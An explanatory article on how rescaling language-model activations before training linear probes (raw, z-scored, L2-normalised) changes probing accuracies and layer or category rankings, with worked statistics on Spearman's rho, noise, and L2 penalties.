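# How the preprocessing of activations changes probing results and rankings

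## Linear probes and the ways activations are rescaled before training

Probing tests what information a neural network carries at each stage of its computation. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and train a small separate classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activations contain the labelled property in a form that a simple classifier can use. Before training, researchers can leave the activations as they are, put every dimension on a common scale, or rescale each example's activation vector to the same length. This choice can change which stage of the network appears most informative.

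### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list at a given layer for a given input position is called an activation. It is a vector with d dimensions, where d is usually in the thousands for a language model. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activation at every layer.

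A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding (the vector that stands for the token before the first layer) and everything the layers have added since. The additive form is no guarantee that a simple classifier will find anything in the stream. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, each layer's contribution depends non-linearly on what came before, so methods that assume linearity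 have to stand on their own results.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of training one at each layer. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one offset per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the network unchanged. With two classes, a single row of weights w and a single offset b are enough, and the sign of w·h + b determines the predicted class.

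*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a typical modern set-up. The examples are 240 pairs of sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and the label is which of the two has moral content. Because the probe needs one vector per sentence, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. He then trained one probe at each of the model's 16 layers and measured accuracy on test pairs.

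Plain accuracy is hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, correct for this with (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), and set anything below chance to zero. An accuracy of 60% on a five-way counting task, where guessing gives 20%, then becomes 0.5, as does 75% on a yes-or-no task.

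### From a table of accuracies to a ranking

Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a table of errors. In Alain and Bengio's table for the image classifier ResNet-50, the error is 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth, and it falls at every step except one, where it rises by 0.01. The order of the layers is clear in a table like that. Most tables from language models are flatter, so the conclusions depend a good deal on how one summarizes them.

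Papers most often summarize probing results by reporting the best layer. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report that probes for a preference between short-term and long-term outcomes peak at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. Other papers choose the best layer first and then use it for their later analyses. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, probed four models for the kind of event that would come next in a story. For each model, they picked the layer with the highest mean score on validation data (layer 22 of 64 in one model, layer 36 of 60 in another) and ran their main test comparisons at that layer.

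Reblitz-Richardson reports several summaries: the first layer to reach an accuracy of 0.6, the peak layer, the share of layers at or above 0.6, and the mean over all layers. The peak layer can change when two layers have nearly equal accuracy, and Reblitz-Richardson found it unstable across random seeds. The threshold summaries are sensitive only where the accuracy curve passes close to 0.6. The mean varies least, but it doesn't show where in the network the information is.

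The choice of summary can also change how properties rank in a table of probing results. Reblitz-Richardson followed four properties through the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Mean accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for moral meaning that depends on context, and 6,000 for grammaticality. At step 36,000, mean accuracy was highest for sentiment (0.976), followed by morally loaded words (0.960), grammaticality (0.774), and context-dependent moral meaning (0.769). Both rankings use the same probes and preprocessing, but the first two properties swap places, as do the last two. The last two differ by only 0.005 at step 36,000, while the score for context-dependent moral meaning varies by about 0.030 between different splits of the data.

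To put a number on how well two orderings agree, researchers commonly use Spearman's ρ. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) defines it as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of ranks. If no two items tie, this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and δ is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order.

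*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) supplies real numbers to try it on. The paper probes the language model GPT-OSS-20B at each layer with a linear probe and with an MLP, a small neural network that can also use non-linear patterns. Here are five of its layers, with accuracies for a two-class label at randomly chosen positions:

| Layer | Linear probe | Rank | MLP probe | Rank | δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
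| 3 | .704 | 4 | .730 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | .706 | 3 | .728 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | .709 | 2 | .733 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | .692 | 5 | .729 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | .800 | 1 | .857 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The disagreement comes entirely from layers 3, 4 and 6, whose MLP accuracies are within 0.002 of one another, while retraining the probes with new random seeds gives standard deviations of up to 0.008. Layer 16's lead, the only large difference in the table, is the same under both probes. Spearman's ρ depends only on ranks, so swapping two layers with nearly equal accuracies can lower it as much as swapping two whose accuracies are far apart. A list with many nearly equal items can therefore have a low ρ even when the rankings don't meaningfully disagree.

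High correlations between probes also need careful interpretation. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of genomic models, scored 11 models on 13 tasks with a linear probe and an MLP probe. The two probes' scores had a correlation of ρ = 0.964 across all 143 model-task combinations, but the median correlation within a single task was 0.855. The pooled figure is probably high partly because easy tasks score above hard ones under either probe.

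### The treatments

In the formulas below, x is one activation with entries x₁ to x_d. The vectors μ and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of each dimension over a set of examples.

| Treatment | What the probe receives | Where the statistics come from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | x | none |
| Centring | x − μ | each dimension, across examples |
| Z-scoring | (x − μ)/σ, dimension by dimension | each dimension, across examples |
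| One factor per layer | x/r, with r the RMS (root mean square) of all entries at that layer | the whole layer, across examples |
| L2 normalisation | x/‖x‖, with ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²) | the example itself |
| RMSNorm | √d · x/‖x‖, then a learned scale per dimension | the example itself, plus the model's weights |
| LayerNorm | (x − m)/s, with m and s the mean and standard deviation of x's own entries, then a learned scale and shift | the example itself, plus the model's weights |

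Z-scoring and LayerNorm both subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. Z-scoring computes these for each dimension across the dataset, while LayerNorm computes them for each activation across its dimensions. For example, LayerNorm maps the activations (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0, 3) all to (−1, 1), while z-scoring over the three keeps them distinct.

The activation vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0, 3) can be rescaled in three ways. Z-scoring subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation are 3 and 2.45 for the first dimension, and 5 and 2.16 for the second. L2 normalisation divides each vector by its own length, which is 5, 10 and 3 respectively. Scaling by a single layer-wide factor uses the RMS of all six entries, which is 4.73.

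| Raw | Centred | Z-scored | Divided by layer RMS | L2-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.46) | (0.63, 0.85) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (6, 8) | (3, 3) | (1.22, 1.39) | (1.27, 1.69) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 3) | (−3, −2) | (−1.22, −0.93) | (0, 0.63) | (0, 1) |

The first two vectors point the same way and differ only in length, so L2 normalisation makes them identical. If the label depended on length, no probe could then tell them apart. Z-scoring keeps them distinct, but it makes each example's scaled values depend on the other examples. If the third vector changes from (0, 3) to (0, 30), the z-scored version of (6, 8) goes from (1.22, 1.39) to (1.22, −0.52), although (6, 8) itself has not changed. All three L2-normalised vectors stay the same, because (0, 3) and (0, 30) have the same direction.

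Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, make the same distinction between LayerNorm and batch normalisation, which, like z-scoring, standardises each dimension across many examples. Standardising across examples uses a mean and a standard deviation for each of the d dimensions, and anyone who keeps those 2d numbers can undo it. LayerNorm computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector, and once the model has discarded them, no fixed set of weights can recover them.

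Their paper also explains LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean of a vector's entries removes its component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the remaining steps rescale the result to length √d. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, which makes little difference in practice in the seven language models that Gupta and colleagues examined, because their activations had almost no component along that direction on average. Leaving aside any learned scale and shift, both LayerNorm and RMSNorm are therefore close to L2 normalisation times a constant.

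In the common "pre-layernorm" design, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes, each attention or feed-forward block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the stream itself, which stays unnormalised. A probe on the raw stream therefore has access to differences in vector length that the model's own blocks never receive directly. At the end of the network, the model normalises the stream itself before predicting the next token, and some researchers take their last reading after this step. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, does so for the last of the layers probed, and Theodoridis and colleagues add a reading there to those from the ordinary layers. In such results, the model has already normalised the last reading but not the others, regardless of any preprocessing the researcher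 then applies.

### What researchers do in practice

There is no settled convention for rescaling activations before training linear probes. Theodoridis and colleagues write that most previous work, including Alain and Bengio's paper, trained probes on raw activations. They z-scored the activations instead, computing the mean and standard deviation from the training set separately for each model, task, object distance and layer. They did this because the variances of individual dimensions differed a lot between layers, which can make probes harder to train at some layers than at others. A layer could then get a low score because its probe was poorly trained.

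Z-scoring cannot change whether two classes are linearly separable, because a probe with an offset can compensate for any shift or rescaling of the dimensions by adjusting its weights and offset. But the scale of the inputs can still affect which boundary the probe learns after finite training or under a penalty on large weights.

Jung and colleagues routinely z-score activations. They reuse the training mean and standard deviation on validation and test data, and assign a scale of one to any dimension that never varies. Kirin z-scores the features for one of two kinds of probe and then applies principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. In that case, rescaling also affects which information reaches the probe, because putting all dimensions on one scale changes which directions vary most.

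Reblitz-Richardson's basic recipe trains the probe directly on averaged activations, without standardising them. Reblitz-Richardson divided each layer's activations by their RMS and retrained only for a later test of how much random noise a probe can tolerate.

Some probes rescale activations as part of their own scoring, which is easy to miss. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares several probes, including a linear probe and a cosine-similarity probe. The cosine-similarity probe scores an example by the cosine of its angle to the average positive activation, minus the cosine of its angle to the average negative one. Because a cosine ignores length, this probe L2-normalises every example without a separate preprocessing step to report. The linear probe's score grows with the length of the vector. A gap between the two probes' results could come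 from how each finds its direction or from the loss of length, and comparing the results alone cannot separate these explanations.

These recipes also differ in model, task, penalty and split, so it is hard to tell from them how the rescaling itself affects a ranking. That requires a comparison that varies the rescaling and holds the rest fixed. Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* makes one, with z-scoring as the default and raw and L2-normalised activations as the alternatives.

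## The study in which category rankings stopped agreeing

At the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Bouwens presented a search for the layers at which a language model's activations can be used to identify what kind of task a prompt sets. Bouwens ran 215 prompts in 16 categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, through four instruction-tuned models (language models trained further to follow requests). Bouwens then recorded the residual stream and trained 128 linear probes on it. That makes 32 probes per model, which would fit one 16-way probe at every layer of a 32-layer model.

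Some categories, including the two just named, became decodable earlier than others. The models differed more in their late layers, where Mistral-7B lost accuracy and Llama-8B's probe confidence became more concentrated. The default category ranking, which used z-scored activations, correlated at ρ = 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and at ρ = 0.101 with the ranking from L2-normalised ones. Bouwens concluded that the fine-grained orderings were too sensitive to preprocessing to rely on, and described the results in early, middle and late bins instead.

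Small shifts in a category's best layer often leave it in the same bin. A move from layer 14 to layer 17 out of 32 stays in the middle third, although a category near the edge of a bin can still change bins. The bins are probably more stable than the exact orderings, but the abstract gives no figure for how well they agree under raw or L2-normalised activations.

The abstract also leaves out details that affect how to interpret the two correlations. It does not specify what was ranked, which could be each category's accuracy, the layer where the category first becomes decodable, or the layer where its accuracy peaks. It also omits the strength of the L2 penalty (which penalizes large probe weights), the split between training and test prompts, and the number of items used to compute each ρ.

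Bouwens describes the agreement as dropping to these values. The drop is measured from 1, which is the z-scored ranking's agreement with itself on the same data. But two rankings built the same way from different sets of 215 prompts would not agree perfectly either, so some of the drop could be noise.

### What 215 prompts and 16 categories can resolve

With 215 prompts in 16 categories, each category has about 13. If a probe classifies 80% of a category's prompts correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/13) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. With standard errors this large, the accuracies of two categories would have to differ by about 31 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% confidence level.

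This calculation assumes that every prompt is tested once, as in cross-validation. If the test set were a single held-out fifth of the data, each category would have fewer than three test prompts, and the standard error would be about 0.24. Ranking categories by the layer at which their accuracy peaks or first passes a threshold wouldn't avoid the problem, because the same errors shift that layer.

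A correlation over 16 items is also imprecise in its own right. The usual remedy is Fisher's approximation, which *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* applies to Spearman's ρ. It transforms ρ with the function arctanh, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). Transforming back gives the 95% interval

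tanh(arctanh ρ ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For n = 16, the standard error is 0.277. The last column of the table shows the result if each ρ pooled all four models, giving 64 category-model pairs. This overstates the precision, because the same categories and prompts recur in every model.

| Compared with z-scoring | ρ | 95% interval, 16 items | 95% interval, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.287 | −0.24 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
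| L2-normalised activations | 0.101 | −0.42 to 0.57 | −0.15 to 0.34 |

A variant of the formula in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, which replaces the variance 1/(n − 3) with (1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3), makes almost no difference here. It moves the lower limit of the first interval from −0.24 to −0.25.

If each ρ rests on 16 categories, there is no good evidence that L2 normalisation disturbed the ranking more than raw activations did. The two values differ by 0.19 on Fisher's scale, and the standard error of that difference would be 0.39 if they were independent. Because both use the same z-scored ranking, the actual standard error is somewhat smaller, but the raw and L2 rankings would still have to correlate at about 0.94 for a difference this size to be distinguishable from chance.

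Neither interval extends above 0.69, so strong agreement between the observed rankings is unlikely. A real effect of preprocessing and noise in the scores would both lower ρ, so the intervals are not enough to distinguish them.

Bouwens gives one measure of precision, which is that the design has 80% power only for correlations between models of about ρ = 0.65. Power is the chance that a test detects a correlation of a given size. Fisher's approximation reproduces the figure. A two-sided 5% test detects a correlation when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. With 16 categories,

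arctanh ρ = (1.96 + 0.84)/√13 ≈ 0.777, so ρ ≈ 0.65

The match suggests that the correlations between models were computed across the 16 categories. By the same calculation, a study with 16 categories would detect a true ρ of 0.5 about half the time and a true ρ of 0.3 about one time in five. Detecting a ρ of 0.3 with 80% power would require about 85 categories.

This power figure concerns agreement between models, where zero agreement is a sensible starting assumption because two models might order the categories in unrelated ways. Two pipelines applied to the same activations should give related rankings, so the test should be whether those rankings differ more than noise alone would explain.

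### How small changes scramble an order

Suppose a change in preprocessing moves each of six accuracies by at most two points. The table shows the same changes applied to close scores and to widely spread ones, with ranks in brackets.

| Category | Change | Close, before | Close, after | Spread, before | Spread, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 84.0 (1) | 82.5 (4) | 95 (1) | 93.5 (1) |
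| B | +1.0 | 83.5 (2) | 84.5 (1) | 85 (2) | 86.0 (2) |
| C | −2.0 | 83.0 (3) | 81.0 (6) | 75 (3) | 73.0 (3) |
| D | +1.0 | 82.5 (4) | 83.5 (3) | 65 (4) | 66.0 (4) |
| E | +2.0 | 82.0 (5) | 84.0 (2) | 55 (5) | 57.0 (5) |
| F | +0.5 | 81.5 (6) | 82.0 (5) | 45 (6) | 45.5 (6) |

ρ is 0.14 for the scores that are close together and 1 for those that are spread out. With 13 test prompts, each prompt is worth 7.7 points of accuracy, so accuracy cannot change by only two points.

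Such coarse scores also produce ties. Thirteen prompts allow only 14 possible accuracies, and if at least ten are correct in every category, the 16 categories share only four values. The standard method gives tied categories the average of the ranks they occupy, but some code ranks them in the order they are listed. If it does so under both pipelines, both rankings contain the same arbitrary order, which raises ρ.

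Ranks are especially unstable when categories tie at the top of the scale. If ten of the 16 categories score 13 out of 13, each gets rank 5.5, and a category that then misses a single prompt falls to rank 10. Categories that first become decodable at the same layer tie in the same way.

Ties can also make the usual error estimates for ρ inaccurate. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* (Ornstein and Lyhagen, 2016) reports simulations of pairs of variables with five possible values each and a true ρ of 0.425. The simulations tested that true value at the 5% level, so a sound method should have rejected it 5% of the time. A common approximation that ignores ties and assumes the variables are unrelated rejected it 4% of the time with 25 items, but 62% of the time with 800. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by redrawing items from the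 data, rejected it between 5% and 6% of the time. With 16 categories, having so few items is probably a bigger problem for the intervals above than ties are.

### How much of the collapse could be noise

Noise in the scores weakens a correlation in a predictable way. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives the classical formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Rearranged to predict the observed value, it is

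observed ρ ≈ true ρ × √(reliability A × reliability B)

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) define reliability as τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the variance between items that comes from real differences between them. Here τ is the standard deviation of the true scores and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks.

In a study like Bouwens's, a category's true score would be its average over many new sets of prompts, and σ would be about 0.11. The reliability then depends on how much the true scores differ between categories.

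| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 |

If two pipelines have the same true ordering and equal reliability, the formula predicts an observed ρ equal to that reliability. True differences of about seven points between categories would therefore give ρ ≈ 0.29, almost exactly the value for raw activations, even if preprocessing had no real effect.

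That calculation assumes that the two pipelines make independent errors, which is unlikely when they use the same prompts. An ambiguous prompt tends to mislead a probe no matter how the activations are scaled. Li and Ni had the same problem when they compared two measures of how hard an image is to classify, both from the same training run. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15, and one of 0.6 raised it by 0.29.

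For two pipelines with equal reliability R, and errors that correlate at c, the expected value becomes

observed ρ ≈ R × true ρ + (1 − R) × c

With R = 0.29, identical true orderings and c = 0.5, this gives 0.64 instead of 0.29. If the true orderings are identical, the expected ρ is never lower than c, however unreliable the scores are. Noise alone can therefore explain a ρ of 0.287 or 0.101 only if the two pipelines' errors are weakly related, although the wide intervals around both values make this conclusion less certain.

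Whether that is plausible depends on the unreported details. If each pipeline had its own random split, the training sets would differ and the errors would overlap less. The probes could also add unshared errors. With about 200 prompts in a space of thousands of dimensions, many boundaries fit the training data equally well, and preprocessing affects which one a probe learns. Two such boundaries could misclassify different prompts but have the same accuracy on every category over a large test set. Preprocessing would then have changed individual predictions without changing which categories are really more decodable. I think noise probably explains a good part of the collapse, but it would explain all of it only if the errors were surprisingly unrelated.

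Correcting the observed ρ by dividing it by the reliabilities works badly in small samples. The corrected value can exceed 1, as in an example Moss uses to motivate a method for putting intervals around it. Li and Ni applied the correction within each of 100 image classes, with about 500 images per class and two training runs, and got correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of them. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero. In their simulations with 20 items, three repeats and a reliability of 0.2, at least one reliability failed that test 94% of the time. A study with 16 categories has even fewer items, so it is in no better position to use the correction.

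A more direct approach is to measure how consistently one pipeline ranks the categories across different prompts. A researcher would train z-scored probes on two separate sets of prompts and compute ρ between the resulting category rankings. If ρ were about 0.3, the 0.287 for raw activations would be no worse than repeating the original experiment, whereas a ρ of 0.9 would mean that rescaling had reordered the categories. Bouwens's abstract doesn't report this figure, so its two correlations can be compared only with 1, the correlation of any ranking with itself.

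The comparison would be conservative, because pipelines that share prompts also share some errors, which should make them agree more. If they still agree less than one pipeline does across separate sets of prompts, noise in the prompts is a poor explanation for the disagreement. A rough version could split the existing 215 prompts into two halves, each with six or seven prompts per category. Halving the data lowers reliability, but the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the full set's reliability from the agreement r between halves, so 0.5 becomes 0.67. This estimate is approximate for probes, because halving the data also leaves fewer prompts to train on.

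### Noise from the arithmetic

Activations can also change slightly even when the prompts and preprocessing stay the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many inputs the hardware processes together (the batch size). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for three language models. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed under one setting and tested it on activations computed under the others.

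For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy moved by at most 0.47 points, and only 0.076% of predictions changed. With the high-precision 32-bit format and only the batch size varying, none of 201,960 predictions changed.

The effect was larger for tokens that the models generated. Rounding sometimes changes which of two closely matched next words a model picks, and the two runs then continue with different text. Accuracy then moved by up to 2.35 points. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of predictions changed, nearly all of them in runs whose text had diverged. Average accuracy at that position moved by only 0.31 points, because predictions that became wrong largely offset others that became right. Changes cancel out less in categories of 13 prompts, where one changed prediction moves accuracy by 7.7 points.

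At Khatri's rates, about six of the 215 prompts would get a different prediction from a probe on the twentieth generated token, which could reorder several categories with close scores. With a probe on the prompt itself, one prediction would change in roughly six repetitions of the whole experiment. These rates come from two-way tasks, and a 16-way probe may have more near-ties between classes.

Rounding is still unlikely to explain why Bouwens's pipelines disagree. If all three used one stored set of activations, as is usual, they shared the same rounding errors. Retraining is a more likely source of small differences. Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't use that study to compare the effect of rounding with that of a new random seed.

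### A benchmark where the order mostly held

The genomic benchmark *GENEB*, by contrast, found close agreement between linear and MLP probes (pooled ρ = 0.964). It changed the type of probe and kept the normalisation fixed, so it doesn't test preprocessing, but it does show what keeps a ranking stable when the method changes.

The benchmark scores each pair with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over 13 tasks and five random seeds, the 11 models' scores with the linear probe ranged from 0.427 to 0.605. Switching to the MLP probe changed a model's average score by a mean of 0.012 in either direction, and the two rankings of models had a correlation of ρ = 0.973. Only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. In two of those pairs, the models' linear-probe scores were within 0.006 of each other. In the third, HyenaDNA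 gained 0.052 and just overtook the model above it.

Within single tasks the agreement varied much more, even though the models, the two types of probe and the preprocessing were the same in every task. ρ was 0.982 for telling coding from non-coding DNA, 0.391 for one task on promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts), and −0.082 for a task on regulatory regions. The paper attributes the negative value to scores so close together that noise decided their order. Closely bunched scores could also explain a low ρ over 16 categories.

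High agreement between rankings can also mislead. *GENEB* repeated the linear probes with five strengths of the L2 penalty, spanning a factor of 10,000. With one labelled example per class, the model rankings agreed at an average of 0.993. *GENEB* interprets this as a sign that the rankings reflect the quality of the models' representations. A simpler explanation is that the penalty does not change the predictions in a two-class task with one example of each class. Whatever the penalty, this kind of linear probe puts its boundary halfway between the two examples, at right angles to the line joining them, and only the length of the weight vector changes. The rankings would therefore agree almost perfectly across penalties even if a different pair of examples would have reversed them.

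With all the training data, the same change of penalty had a large effect. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.766 and was 0.436 for the least similar pair of penalties. Noise is an unlikely cause, because the test data and random seeds were the same and some of the changes were very large. The average score of one model, LucaOne, ranged from 0.415 to 0.614 depending on the penalty, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst models under the benchmark's usual setting. The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so changing the preprocessing can reorder results in the same way.

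## Why rescaling changes a linear probe

A linear probe can represent the same boundaries on z-scored activations as on raw ones, but the scale of the activations affects which boundary it learns.

### One boundary in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a two-class probe trained on z-scored activations has weights v and offset a. Its score for an activation x is

Σ v_j (x_j − μ_j)/σ_j + a

Collecting the terms gives a probe that reads raw activations and has the same score for every x:

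w_j = v_j/σ_j and b = a − Σ w_j μ_j

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2026) uses this conversion to turn probes trained on z-scored activations into directions to add to a model's raw activations. The conversion also works in reverse, so every probe on raw activations has an equivalent on z-scored activations that makes the same predictions. If training simply found the boundary with the lowest loss, and only one boundary had that loss, preprocessing would not affect predictions.

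Rescaling the inputs does not change the error of linear regression without a penalty. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (2025) compares feature scalings on several prediction tasks. When predicting the strength of concrete, linear regression had an error of 8.2986 under every scaling. The error of k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the closest training examples and so depends on how distance is measured, ranged from 5.41 to 9.50.

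Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove the same result for logistic regression, the usual choice for a two-class linear probe. Suppose the best unpenalised probe has weight w_k on dimension k, and we multiply that dimension by γ. If we also change the weight to w_k/γ, the dimension contributes (w_k/γ)(γx_k) = w_k x_k to the score, as before. Any probe on the old data can be converted this way into a probe on the new data with the same scores and loss, so converting the old best probe gives the new best probe. Rescaling therefore leaves the predictions unchanged and divides the weight by γ.

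### What an L2 penalty charges for

Most probes don't minimise the loss alone. They add an L2 penalty, which for a probe on z-scored activations is λ Σ v_j². Because v_j = σ_j w_j, the same penalty in raw coordinates is

λ Σ σ_j² w_j²

The L2 penalty for a probe on raw activations is λ Σ w_j². For the probe's score to rise by 1 when dimension j rises by one standard deviation, the probe needs a weight of 1/σ_j, which adds λ/σ_j² to the penalty. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 50 and another has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for using the first is 1/2,500 of the penalty for using the second. After z-scoring, the same effect requires a weight of 1 and adds λ to the penalty in every dimension.

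Linear regression with squared error shows how large the effect is. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and the loss is an average over examples, the penalty multiplies each unpenalised weight by σ_j²/(σ_j² + λ). With λ = 1, this gives:

| Standard deviation of the dimension | Share of the weight left, raw | Share of the weight left, z-scored |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9996 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
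| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

On raw activations, the penalty barely shrinks the contribution of the widest dimension and almost eliminates that of the narrowest. Logistic regression has no formula this simple, but its penalty also favours wide dimensions.

The penalty also depends on the overall scale of the activations. If every activation is c times larger, the weights w/c give the same scores as w did before, and their penalty is λ‖w‖²/c². Training on activations ten times larger therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by 100. Activations in many models grow with depth, so using the same λ for every layer penalises probes on early layers more heavily than probes on late ones.

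Choosing λ separately for each layer corrects for overall scale, because λ can absorb the factor c². It can't correct for differences in scale between dimensions, which would take a separate λ for each dimension. Gao and colleagues tune λ and also z-score the activations, so that a few high-variance dimensions don't dominate the tuning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, do both for much the same reason.

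Gao and colleagues found that the choice of λ can change accuracy substantially even after z-scoring. They probed six language models on six two-class tasks, once with λ tuned on validation data and once with λ fixed at one divided by the number of training examples. Tuning raised accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.52 points. The gain varied widely. For Qwen-32B, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.0% on hate speech but only from 93.4% to 93.5% on statements about cities.

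The order of the tasks hardly changes, though. In five of the six models, the six tasks rank in the same order by average accuracy under the fixed and tuned penalties. In the sixth, two tasks tie under the tuned penalty but are 2.8 points apart under the fixed one. Changing a setting can therefore shift scores by several points without changing the ranking of well-separated tasks.

### A two-feature example

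A mean-difference probe shows the effect of scale without any training. It uses the difference between the two class means as its weights and places the boundary halfway between them. A logistic probe approaches this probe under a very strong penalty. When the weights are zero and the classes are equal in size, logistic regression gives every example a probability of one half, and its loss falls fastest in the direction of the mean difference. A strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so they point in nearly that direction.

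Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated features, normally distributed within each class. Feature 1 has a within-class standard deviation of 50 and class means 10 apart. Feature 2 has a within-class standard deviation of 1 and class means 2 apart. Feature 2 is much more informative, since its class means are 2 standard deviations apart, compared with only 0.2 for feature 1.

Z-scoring divides each feature by its standard deviation over all examples, which the gap between the classes increases. This standard deviation is 50.2 for feature 1 and 1.41 for feature 2.

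| | Raw | Z-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the gap in each feature) | (10, 2) | (0.20, 1.41) |
| Distance between the classes' mean scores | 104 | 2.04 |
| Standard deviation of scores within a class | 500 | 1.02 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 84% |

The accuracy is the normal probability of falling on the correct side of a boundary halfway between the two class means. The boundary is 0.104 standard deviations from each mean for the raw probe and 1.00 for the z-scored one. The raw probe gives feature 1 five times the weight of feature 2, so feature 1's spread causes most of the variation in the score. A probe on feature 2 alone would reach 84%, as would an unpenalised logistic probe with plenty of data, whether or not the activations were z-scored.

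Z-scoring can also lower accuracy. Suppose the wide feature is the informative one, with a standard deviation of 50 and a gap of 100, and there are also 1,000 features with a standard deviation of 1 and no real gap. With 50 training examples per class, the estimated gap in each useless feature is typically off by about 0.2. On raw activations these errors are negligible next to a gap of 100, and the mean-difference probe scores about 84%. Z-scoring shrinks the useful gap to 1.41 but leaves the 1,000 errors at about 0.2 each, and their combined noise cuts accuracy to about 56%. Whether z-scoring helps therefore depends on whether the property is in the wide or the narrow dimensions, which can vary between categories in the same study.

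### When every labelling fits

When there are many more examples than dimensions, the data largely determine the probe, and a weak penalty has little effect. Probes on language models often have few examples relative to the number of dimensions. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, and no activation vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear probe can fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. For random points with random labels, a perfect fit is usually possible up to about two examples per dimension. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) starts from this classical limit.

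Gao and colleagues tested for this directly at 28 layers on each of their six tasks. A linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The true number may be higher, because some training runs failed to converge and could have missed a boundary that separates the classes perfectly.

With only 215 prompts, Bouwens's probes could almost certainly classify every training prompt correctly under all three kinds of preprocessing. That z-scoring preserves separability is therefore very little evidence of how accurate they are on new prompts.

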